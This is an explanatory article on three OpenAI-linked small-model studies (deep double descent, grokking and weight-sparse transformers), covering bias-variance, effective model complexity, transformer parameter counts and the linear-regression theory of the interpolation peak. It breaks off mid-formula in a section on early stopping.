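# OpenAI's small-model deep learning studies: double descent, grokking and weight-sparse transformers

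## Training, generalization and model size: the ideas needed

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI researchers, some with academic co-authors, published three studies on deep double descent, grokking and weight-sparse transformers. The neural networks in these studies were tiny compared with the ever larger models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is known for. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that a network's errors on new examples can fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on tables of arithmetic and found that some began to answer unseen entries correctly long after they had memorized the ones they were given. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the connections inside language models to zero so that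 people could trace how the models perform simple tasks.

OpenAI's share of the work varied. The double descent paper had six authors, five at Harvard University and one, Ilya Sutskever, at OpenAI. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the Harvard authors, did part of the research as an intern at OpenAI. The other two papers came from inside the company. All three became influential, which is a little puzzling because OpenAI has so much computing power and these studies used small models. Anyone can repeat the grokking experiments, for example, on a single graphics processor.

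### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The layers multiply their inputs by numbers called parameters, or weights, and model size is usually measured by how many parameters there are. Training starts with random values for the parameters. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts them all slightly in those directions. This procedure is called gradient descent. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples.

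A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing them, so researchers hold back other examples as a test set. The network's error on this set is the test error. Some papers instead report accuracy on a validation set, which serves the same purpose in the studies here. Both measure generalization, meaning performance on examples not used in training. A model overfits when it fits the training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

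In a blog post also titled *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues explain overfitting with a standard exercise, which starts with points on a cubic curve and adds a little random noise to each. A straight line fitted to the points misses many of them. A cubic fits well and predicts new points well. Polynomials of higher degree predict less well, and the worst is the one with just enough freedom to pass through every noisy point, because it has to swing wildly to do so.

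Statisticians explain this pattern with the bias-variance trade-off. Imagine fitting the same kind of model to many different training sets from the same source. Bias is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions differ from one training set to another. For squared error, the expected test error at any point is

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

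where the last term is the randomness in the data that no model can remove. The straight line has high bias and low variance. The wildly swinging polynomial has low bias and high variance. If bias falls and variance rises as models become more complex, a graph of test error against complexity has the shape of a U, with the best model at the bottom. Past that point, in the textbook view that Nakkiran and colleagues summarize, "larger models are worse."

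The equation is a mathematical identity, so no experiment could refute it. The U shape also requires variance to keep rising with model size, and large networks gave reason to doubt that. Nakkiran and colleagues point to a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors on networks that can fit even random labels. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network that reproduces all of them must have room to memorize its training set. When trained on real labels, networks of this kind did much better on many tasks than smaller ones, although the classical account places them far up the right-hand side of the U. Practitioners generally assumed that larger models are better. About the only thing they and the statisticians agreed on was that more data always helps.

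The second half of the polynomial exercise suggests how both camps could be right. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has far more coefficients than there are data points, so infinitely many such polynomials pass through all the points. In the blog post, gradient descent found one that stayed quite close to the original cubic. A reader objected in the comments that this result depends on how the polynomial's building blocks are scaled, and that another natural scaling makes the huge polynomial overfit too. The researchers tried it and agreed, but added that the new curve was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, and that its test error was much lower than that of a polynomial of degree 20. The point at which a model and its training procedure can only just fit all the training data is called the interpolation threshold, and overfitting in this example is worst around it.

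### Inside a transformer

The double descent experiments used both image networks and transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models. The grokking and weight-sparse studies used only transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or parts of words, and a GPT-style transformer learns to predict each token from those before it. Each equation in the grokking study was a row of five tokens, a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stood for an operation such as addition.

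The network first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The length of the list is the model's width. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back into it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each position in the list is a residual channel.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter lists from the residual stream at each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token up to and including itself, and sums the products to get one score per token. It converts the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and uses them as weights to average the values. Tokens whose keys match the query well therefore contribute most to the average. In the equation a ∘ b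 = c, the network predicts c at the equals sign, and information about a and b can get there only through attention. A layer usually has several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own set of queries, keys and values.

The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual channels, applies a fixed function that suppresses most negative values, and adds multiples of the result back into the channels.

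Counting parameters is easy once these parts are in place. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the formula for the standard proportions. In a model of width d, attention needs four matrices of d × d numbers per layer (for queries, keys, values and output). The MLP has 4d neurons, each with d weights coming in and d going out, which makes 8d². The total is

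N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

The grokking network had two layers and a width of 128, which gives 393,216 parameters, consistent with the roughly 400,000 that Power and colleagues report.

This count leaves out the embeddings, which can make up most of a small model's parameters. A language model of the same shape with the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have about 6.4 million embedding parameters, sixteen times as many as all its other parameters combined. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) contrasts OpenAI's practice of excluding embeddings with that of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study that included them.

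### Circuits and superposition

Someone can know every parameter of a network without understanding how it works. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a short account of the weight-sparse study for general readers, describes an ordinary network as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer that web. Researchers usually look for a circuit, the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out one behavior, such as closing a bracket in computer code. Gao and colleagues call the units nodes and the connections edges, and they define both as finely as possible, so that an edge is one nonzero weight.

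Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the search harder than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept. One proposed cause is superposition, an idea Gao and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and co-authors. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has units can do so by representing each concept as a pattern across several units, with each unit taking part in several patterns.

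For example, two neurons define a plane, and three concepts can share it as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is active at full strength, a measurement along its own arrow gives 1 and a measurement along either of the others gives −½. Setting negative values to zero removes this error. If two concepts are active together, each measures only ½. Sharing therefore causes little error as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but a single neuron's activity reflects a mixture of concepts.

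Gao and colleagues present superposition as a hypothesis about why networks are hard to understand. They describe an ordinary network as approximating a much larger, untangled one with few connections, which suggests training the untangled kind directly. They use "weight-sparse" for networks in which most weights are exactly zero, and "dense" for ordinary networks, in which almost none are.

### What training costs

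The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on ordinary decimal numbers. For transformers there is a convenient rule for the total:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training performs for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass then calculates how the loss depends on every parameter and on every intermediate result. Each of those two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four more.

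Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. For 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would take a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second about 3,640 days. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys, which Brown and colleagues say is usually less than 10 percent of the total for the models they considered. More recently, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied the rule to dense Qwen3 language models.

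"Tokens" means all tokens processed, including repeats, so a network that goes over a tiny dataset thousands of times can use far more compute than the dataset's size suggests. The rule does not apply directly to the image networks in the double descent study because they are convolutional. They slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture, using each weight many times per image.

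Some large models are built from many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. For these models, the parameter count in the rule is the number active per token. In August 2025 OpenAI released such a model with openly available weights, gpt-oss-120b, which according to AIwire (2025) has 120 billion parameters and activates 5.1 billion of them at a time. Such models are not weight-sparse, since almost all their weights are nonzero.

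### OpenAI's large models, and what counts as small

The first large model that matters here is GPT-2, which OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes as a direct scale-up of the company's earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Early in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave this strategy a quantitative basis. They found that, with enough data, a language model's loss falls smoothly as a power of its parameter count, with an exponent of about 0.076. Each doubling of the count cuts the loss by only about 5%, but the trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size with no sign of ending. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, followed within months.

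| Date | Network | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion parameters |
| December 2019 | Double descent study | 1.56 million parameters in one typical image network; others smaller and larger |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters |
| 2022 | Grokking study | about 400,000 parameters, without embeddings |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | none |
| November 2025 | Weight-sparse study | up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters |

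OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-5 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025), so the size ratio between it and the sparse models in the most recent of the three studies can't be calculated exactly. OpenAI says only that the sparse models are "much smaller than frontier models."

The news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that each earlier GPT release was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, though its total development, including experiments, probably took more. OpenAI nevertheless continued to train at large scale rather than turn to small models. In 2026 it used 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó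 GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs*.

Whether a model counts as "small" depends on the date. OpenAI's leading language model of 2018 had about 100 million parameters. In February 2019, the company withheld the full GPT-2 and released a "much smaller" version with 117 million parameters to researchers. In 2020, it called a model with 125 million parameters GPT-3 Small. The image networks in the double descent study were also small only compared with GPT-2. The largest in the study's main series was a standard ResNet18, an ordinary design for image classification at the time.

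The word "small" can also refer to different quantities. The grokking network had few parameters and very little data. One of its tasks, addition modulo 97, has only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible equations, and the network trained on a fraction of them. The weight-sparse study used simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a line of Python code. In that study, size mainly means the number of nonzero weights. Only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models, so a very wide model with a large total parameter count can still have few working connections.

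## Deep double descent (2019): the experiments

The double descent study was mainly Harvard's work, and OpenAI had a smaller part in it than in the other two studies. In the acknowledgements, Nakkiran and colleagues thank OpenAI, the Simons Institute in Berkeley and Harvard's theory group for "a research environment that enabled this kind of work." The only computing resources they credit came from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

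The paper was therefore closer to a university project with a company taking part than to a case of a rich company choosing to work on a small scale. People at OpenAI did influence its direction, though. Christopher Olah, then an interpretability researcher there, suggested plotting the results against both model size and training time, and that plot led the team to investigate double descent over the course of training. Nakkiran and colleagues presented the paper in 2020 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

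### Earlier work on double descent

The authors did not discover double descent and did not say they had. The name comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, who proposed it as a general pattern and found it in random forests and simple neural networks, among other methods. One of their experiments used 4,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and networks with a single layer of hidden neurons. Each image has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, so a network with H hidden neurons has

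parameters = 785H + 10(H + 1)

The network had to fit 40,000 numbers, ten outputs for each of 4,000 images. Its test error peaked when it had about 40,000 parameters, which takes only 50 hidden neurons, and then fell again as the network grew.

Others had seen the same shape much earlier. Loog, Viering and colleagues, in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), traced it to a 1989 experiment by F. Vallet and co-authors on artificial data, and pointed to very similar curves on real data in a 2000 paper by Robert Duin. Physicists had also seen it. Stefano Spigler and co-authors, in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018), related the sharp peak in a network's error to jamming, the sudden transition that physicists study in packed particles.

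It was still doubtful whether the effect occurred in the kinds of networks that people actually used. Some of the earlier evidence also had a weakness. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks are so sensitive to their random starting values that variation between runs can hide the curve. Above the threshold, they started from random values. Rohin Shah, who reviewed both papers in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, objected that changing the method at the threshold could itself produce a peak there. Belkin and colleagues had also run the experiment without reusing weights and considered the peak "clearly discernible", but Shah thought it could be noise.

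### Networks, data and training

Nakkiran and colleagues used three families of networks and varied only the width within each. The first family was ResNet18s, which are convolutional networks. Their successive blocks have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters (small sets of weights that slide across the image), and the standard ResNet18 has k = 64.

The second family was a plainer convolutional network (CNN) with five layers, four of them convolutional with the same pattern of widths. Adding up its parameters layer by layer gives

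parameters = 378k² + 152k + 10

At k = 64 this comes to 1,558,026 parameters, the number given in the paper. Halving the width removes about three quarters of the parameters, so a modest range of widths covers a wide range of model sizes.

The third family was transformers for translation, with six layers, eight attention heads per layer, and MLPs four times as wide as the embedding. Unlike a GPT model, this type of transformer has one part that processes the original sentence and another that generates the translation.

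The image networks learned to classify small color photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes and 50,000 training images each. The transformers learned to translate German to English from IWSLT'14, a set of about 160,000 sentences from TED talks, and English to French from 200,000 sentences of WMT'14, a larger dataset.

The researchers trained the networks for a long time, using either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, a version that adapts the step size for each parameter. With Adam, the image networks trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the full set of images), or about 1.6 million steps at 128 images per step. With SGD, they usually trained for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs. The transformers trained for 80,000 steps.

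By default, the team used no explicit regularization on the image networks. Regularization techniques keep a model from fitting its training set too closely. Examples are weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Belkin and colleagues had already warned that any kind of regularization can weaken or hide the peak. Many of the image experiments did use data augmentation, which randomly crops each picture and sometimes flips it, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice.

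The researchers also deliberately corrupted some of the labels. With 20% label noise, each training image had a 20% chance of carrying a wrong label, drawn at random from the other classes. They drew the wrong labels once, before training, so an image of a cat labeled "truck" kept that label in every epoch and in every cropped or flipped version. A network could therefore reach zero training error only by memorizing such mistakes. In the paper's first graph, the test labels are noisy too, so even a perfect classifier would have a test error of 15%. The other graphs use correct test labels.

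### Effective model complexity

Belkin and colleagues measured a model's capacity by counting its parameters. That count cannot describe what happens during training, since a network has as many parameters after one epoch as after 4,000. It also stays the same when someone corrupts the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues replaced it with a measure that covers the whole training procedure, which they named effective model complexity (EMC). For a training procedure T,

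EMC(T) = max { n : E[ Error_S(T(S)) ] ≤ ε }

Here S is a set of n examples drawn at random from a data source, T(S) is the network produced by training on S, and Error_S is that network's error on S. E is the average over draws of S, and ε is a small tolerance. EMC is therefore the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly on average.

If a narrow network trained for 100 epochs can fit at most 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, its EMC is 20,000. A wider network, or the same one trained for more epochs, might fit 50,000. Label noise lowers the EMC because arbitrary labels are harder to fit, and data augmentation lowers it because the network has to fit many versions of each image.

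The paper's central claim, the generalized double descent hypothesis, compares EMC with n, the number of training examples actually in use:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that raises EMC will lower the test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any change that raises EMC will also lower the test error.
- If EMC is about equal to n, a change that raises EMC may lower the test error or raise it.

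More complexity therefore lowers test error except in a critical interval around the interpolation threshold (EMC = n). The rising half of the textbook U-shaped error curve must lie inside that interval.

"Deep Double Descent" calls the hypothesis informal. The authors had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1 as a rule of thumb. They could not say exactly what "sufficiently" smaller or larger means, and they did not fully understand how the width of the critical interval depends on the data and the training procedure. These gaps matter because almost any result inside the interval is compatible with the hypothesis. A peak far from the point where a network can just fit its training set would still count against it, as would a peak that did not move with that point.

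EMC also differs from older measures such as Rademacher complexity, which is based on how well a type of model can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity doesn't depend on the true labels or on how long training lasts. Such measures therefore can't explain why the peak moves when the labels get noisier or why a peak can appear partway through training, both of which Nakkiran and colleagues found.

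### Larger models that do worse

The best-known experiment used ResNet18s of increasing width, up to the standard 64, on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. The researchers trained each width five times from different random starts. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where training error approached zero, and then fell again. The researchers called this model-wise double descent.

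Nakkiran and colleagues then changed the conditions to see whether the peak would follow the threshold. With more label noise, a network has to be larger to fit the training set, and the peak moved toward larger networks. Data augmentation and additional training examples moved it in the same direction. A change of optimizer that shifted the threshold also shifted the peak. They report that the peak moved with the threshold in every case they observed. This is the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis, because a peak caused by some peculiarity of one network size would not be expected to move.

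The peak sometimes appeared without label noise. ResNets and CNNs had one on CIFAR-100, a result that *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) later confirmed for that dataset. The translation transformers had one too. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny malicious changes to its input, also produced a prominent peak in the error on images altered in this way.

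For most networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error had a plateau instead of a peak, hardly changing over a range of model sizes. The paper's summary table lists one exception, a CNN trained with Adam and without data augmentation. Adding noise to the labels turned the plateau into a peak.

Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for difficulty, and don't think wrong labels are essential to the effect. More precisely, they think it stands in for misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern in the data and the patterns that a family of models can express. They support this with a thought experiment in which a fixed rule scrambles the labels in such a complicated way that the result looks random to the networks. An ideal classifier could undo the scrambling and do as well as before, but the networks would behave exactly as if the noise were real,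 double descent included. Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, found it unclear what "misspecified" means for a neural network. The CIFAR-100 peaks fit the misspecification view, since sorting images into 100 classes with 500 examples each is harder than sorting them into ten classes with 5,000 each. They don't establish it, because a dataset can be harder in many ways at once.

### Training longer

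If the hypothesis is right, a single large network should pass through all three regimes as it trains. Early on it can fit only a few examples, so its EMC is small, but EMC grows with training and eventually passes n. Test error should then fall, rise and fall again without any change in the network's size. The researchers observed this and named it epoch-wise double descent. As far as they knew, no one had proposed it before.

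Their main illustration follows ResNet18s of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise:

- A large network showed the full pattern, with a peak at about the time it became able to fit the training set.
- A medium-sized network, which barely managed to fit the training set by the end, followed the textbook U, and the best policy was to stop it early.
- A small network never got near zero training error, and its test error simply kept falling.

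The researchers repeated the experiment with three optimizers (Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum) and three schedules for the size of the training steps. The second descent appeared reliably. In some cases, including one with 10% label noise, test error ended up lower than at its first minimum. They concluded that someone who stops training as soon as test error starts to rise may miss a better network later. Evan Hubinger (2019) pointed out in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* that the graphs mark epochs on a logarithmic scale and that the second descent takes quite a lot of training to reach.

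Epoch-wise double descent also depended on label noise much more than the model-wise kind did, as the paper's summary table makes clear. This is a condensed version:

| Data and network | Label noise | Peak as models grow | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN with SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with SGD | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with Adam, no augmentation | none | yes | not reported |
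| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, CNN | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, transformers | none | yes | no |

The last column shows a peak over training time in every setting with label noise that was checked for one, and in none of the settings with unaltered labels. *Deep double descent* states in its main text that epoch-wise double descent occurs "in the presence of label noise", but its abstract omits this condition. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that the noise has to exceed a critical level for the effect to occur.

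### More data that does not help

Changing the number of training examples, n, also moves the threshold, even when the training procedure stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues found that adding examples lowers the overall curve of test error against model size, as expected, but also shifts it to the right, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. A network that is well past the peak with a small training set can therefore be at the peak with a larger one.

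For five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of network sizes, where even four times as many images didn't help. Much smaller and much larger networks did benefit from the extra images.

For transformers translating German into English, the shift was sometimes the stronger effect. The team compared training sets of 4,000 and 18,000 sentences, without adding label noise. At some intermediate widths, the model trained on 18,000 sentences predicted the test translations worse than the one trained on 4,000. The team calls this sample-wise non-monotonicity, meaning that performance does not steadily improve as data grows.

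The result drew a lot of attention because it contradicts the one belief that statisticians and practitioners shared. It holds under rather special conditions: the model had to be of intermediate size, training had to run to completion, and even the larger training set contained only about a ninth of the sentences available in IWSLT'14. When the researchers instead evaluated each transformer at its best point in training, those trained on 18,000 sentences always did better than those trained on 4,000.

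In an appendix, they reproduced the effect with random Fourier features, a method simple enough for the threshold to be known exactly. It amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second learns. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the method's EMC equals the number of features. With 1,000 features, test error should therefore peak at 1,000 training images, and the peak did occur where the two numbers were equal. This is one reason to think the effect has little to do with depth. The effect also occurs in plain linear regression, where mathematicians can analyze it in full.

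### Early stopping and regularization

Early stopping means keeping the version of the network from the point in training when its error on held-out examples was lowest. Many of the effects disappeared when the researchers used optimal early stopping. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since a network never reaches the threshold if training stops before it can fit its training set. In at least one exception, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels still had a peak in error as model size increased. The researchers never saw extra data hurt performance with optimal early stopping, but they knew of no reason why it couldn't and left the question open.

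The effect of weight decay was less clear-cut. A moderate amount, 0.0005, did not remove double descent in CNNs trained on noisy CIFAR-10. When the researchers varied weight decay from 0 to 0.1 on ResNet18s, the results looked much like the graphs for model size, with weight decay controlling the complexity instead. They describe these findings as preliminary, partly because training was unstable at some settings. OpenAI wrote in the summary of its blog post that careful regularization often avoids double descent.

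People who train networks for practical use commonly stop training early, regularize, or both, so they would seldom see the peak even if the hypothesis were entirely correct. Belkin and colleagues had given this as one reason researchers overlooked double descent for so long. It may also explain why, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out, studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it.

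### Why the networks were this size

Nakkiran and colleagues never argue for small networks. They do give reasons for other choices, and these throw some light on the question.

The researchers write that without label noise, the peak in test error is smaller and easy to miss. OpenAI's version of the blog post says that adding noise "amplifies this general behavior and allows us to easily investigate." Exaggerating an effect in order to study it is ordinary experimental practice. It made these experiments less realistic, although the researchers note that real datasets often contain wrong labels too.

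The team chose optimizers and step sizes that fitted the training data well and did not need separate tuning for each experiment. If the researchers had tuned every network individually, a difference between networks of two sizes might have come from the tuning. With fixed settings, they could compare a large number of networks directly.

Boaz Barak, one of the Harvard authors, posted a longer version of the blog post on Windows on Theory, a blog for theoretical computer scientists. It contains the fullest statement of the experiments' purpose. In a section headed "Experiments for Theory", the authors say that any theory of machine learning has to be consistent with double descent. Theorists might hope to prove, for example, that if a network of a certain width learns a task from n examples, a network one unit wider will do at least as well, or that a network which succeeds with n examples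 will succeed with n + 1. The experiments rule out both conjectures in their general form. They also conflict with the common picture of training as a learning phase followed by an overfitting phase, because further training sometimes reverses the overfitting.

Small networks are as good as large ones for refuting a general conjecture, because a single natural counterexample is enough. But a counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is in the largest models, and "Deep Double Descent" makes no claim about them.

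The design of the experiments provides a more practical reason, though Nakkiran and colleagues don't state it. To see a peak, a researcher has to train networks on both sides of the threshold and many close to it, because the peak can be narrow. Belkin and colleagues had warned that anyone who happens to skip that range of sizes will conclude that larger is simply better. Each network also has to train until it fits its data or clearly cannot. Nakkiran and colleagues then repeated the whole sweep for different levels of noise, with and without augmentation, and for different numbers of examples. Larger networks would have increased the computation needed for all these runs.

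The threshold also has to be within reach, and that depends on the dataset. By the rule of thumb that Belkin and colleagues used, a network needs about as many parameters as there are training examples multiplied by classes:

| Dataset | Examples × classes | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST subset | 4,000 × 10 | 40,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 × 10 | 500,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 × 100 | 5 million |
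| ImageNet | about 1 million × 1,000 | about 1 billion |

The rule is crude, since the point of EMC is that parameter count alone doesn't determine the threshold, but it shows roughly how the two datasets differ. On CIFAR-10, a researcher can easily build networks well below and well above the threshold. On ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million photographs, Belkin and colleagues expected many of the networks then in use to be too small to reach it, so that the old U-shaped curve was the better guide.

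The same problem would have arisen with OpenAI's language models. Shah noted that even the largest GPT-2 underfitted its training text. If so, GPT-2 was below the threshold, where the hypothesis agrees with common practice that larger models do better. A sweep of models up to the size of GPT-2, trained on the same text, would probably have shown error falling smoothly, with no peak. The experiment needed networks that were large compared with their datasets, and in 2019 the affordable way to get them was to use small datasets.

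"Deep Double Descent" describes its settings as modern and realistic, and does not present its networks as small. The settings were both modern and realistic compared with much of the earlier work, which had used linear models, or networks with few layers on handwritten digits. Even the plain five-layer CNN could classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at k = 64.

The experiments convinced Shah that double descent was real, which Belkin's paper had failed to do. But Shah wrote that typical users don't add label noise and usually train wider ResNets than most of those in the study, so the effect might not carry over to networks in practical use. This seems fair, since the paper's own results mostly show that larger is better for the widest networks in the sweeps, which are closest to normal practice.

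## Why the error peak appears, and when it disappears

Linear regression has an error peak much like the one in the 2019 networks, and a short formula describes it. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicts a number y by multiplying each of d features by a coefficient and adding the results. The model learns the coefficients from n examples. The ratio g = d/n stands in for model size, and the interpolation threshold is at g = 1.

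In the simplest version, the features are independent random numbers with variance 1, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The signal strength, r², is the sum of the squared true coefficients, and s² is the variance of the noise. Below the threshold, ordinary least squares gives a single best fit. Above it, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent reaches this solution if all the coefficients start at zero.

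When d and n are both large, the results are

risk = s² g/(1 − g) for g < 1

risk = r² (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1

where the risk is the average squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free answer. The term with r² is bias. With fewer examples than features, the data determine the coefficients in only n of d directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in the others. On average a share n/d of the signal lies in the n directions, so the model loses the remaining 1 − 1/g. The two terms with s² are variance, and swapping d and n turns one into the other.

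With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the formula gives:

| g = d/n | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Close to the threshold, regression does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has a risk of 1. Adding examples to a model of fixed size lowers g, so the table shows the effect when read from the bottom up. Lowering g from 2 to 1.1 takes nearly twice as many examples and more than triples the risk. This is the simplest form of the 2019 study's finding that more data can hurt.

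### How the threshold magnifies noise

Suppose a linear model has two features and two training examples, (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true y equals the first feature, so y should be 1 for both. If noise raises the second y to 1.1, the only coefficients that fit both examples are 0 and 1, when the true ones are 1 and 0. For a new example, (1, −1), the model predicts −1 instead of 1, so noise of 0.1 has produced an error of 2.

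The two training examples barely differ, so fitting a small difference in y takes a large change in the coefficients. With many features and equally many examples, there is nearly always some direction in which the examples barely vary, and only one set of coefficients fits them exactly.

With a third feature that equals 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, many solutions fit the data. In the smallest one, the same noise changes the coefficients by a vector of length 0.06, compared with 1.4 without the third feature. Extra examples also help, because the model no longer has to fit each one exactly and the noise partly averages out.

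### When the second descent goes lower

In the table, the risk never falls back to its g = 0.5 level during the second descent. Its lowest value above the threshold is 0.75, at g = 2. After that, bias grows faster than variance shrinks, and the risk climbs toward 1. Making the model larger doesn't help here because even the smallest model includes every feature that matters.

Hastie and colleagues also studied misspecified models, which lack some of the features that determine y. If the model's features carry a fraction κ of the signal, the missing part adds r²(1 − κ) directly to the risk. It also acts as extra noise, so s² becomes s² + r²(1 − κ) in the variance terms. This supports the 2019 study's view that wrong labels can stand in for misspecification, at least in linear regression.

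Adding features now reveals more of the signal, and the lowest risk can lie above the threshold. For example, if the missing fraction is 1/(1 + g) and r² and s² are as before, the risk never drops below 1 for g < 1 but reaches about 0.94 near g = 6, a small gain. The gain is larger in another of the paper's models, where each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. More features then average out the measurement noise, and the risk keeps falling as g increases beyond 1.

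This last case looks most like a neural network that improves as it gets wider. But the mathematical link to neural networks is partial, and Hastie and colleagues note that it applies when training hardly moves the weights from their starting values. Networks usually learn their own features, while the features in these models are fixed.

### Removing the peak with regularization

If large coefficients cause the peak, penalizing them should reduce it. Ridge regression penalizes them by adding λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss, much as weight decay does in a neural network. In a direction where the examples vary by an amount γ, ordinary least squares multiplies the noise by 1/γ, which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Ridge regression multiplies it by γ/(γ² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ).

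Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that this is enough in the simple model above. With the best λ, which is d s²/r² for any number of examples, more data never raises the expected risk. At the five ratios in the table, the tuned risks are about 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92, with no peak. They also proved that, for models fitted to a random projection of the features, a larger model is never worse when each uses its best penalty.

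They then trained the five-layer image networks from the 2019 study on CIFAR-100, where the peak appears even with correct labels. With weight decay tuned separately for each width, test error was "largely monotonic" as the networks grew. No single value worked best at every width, which may be why the moderate, fixed weight decay in the 2019 experiments did not remove the peak.

Tuning doesn't always prevent error from rising with more data. The same paper gives a counterexample with two features, one of them rare and very noisy, in which the best-tuned risk rises slightly, from under 8.157 with one training example to over 8.179 with two. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one almost none, but ridge regression applies the same penalty to both. Nakkiran and colleagues also left open why large networks often improve steadily with more data even when nobody has tuned the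 regularization carefully.

### The peak during training

According to the 2019 study, test error peaks during training when EMC, the number of examples the procedure can fit, passes the threshold. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue for a different cause in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*.

They analyzed linear regression with far more examples than features. After t steps of gradient descent, each feature contributes approximately

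U(t) = v b² (1 − ηv)^(2t) + (s²/n) (1 − (1 − ηv)^t)²

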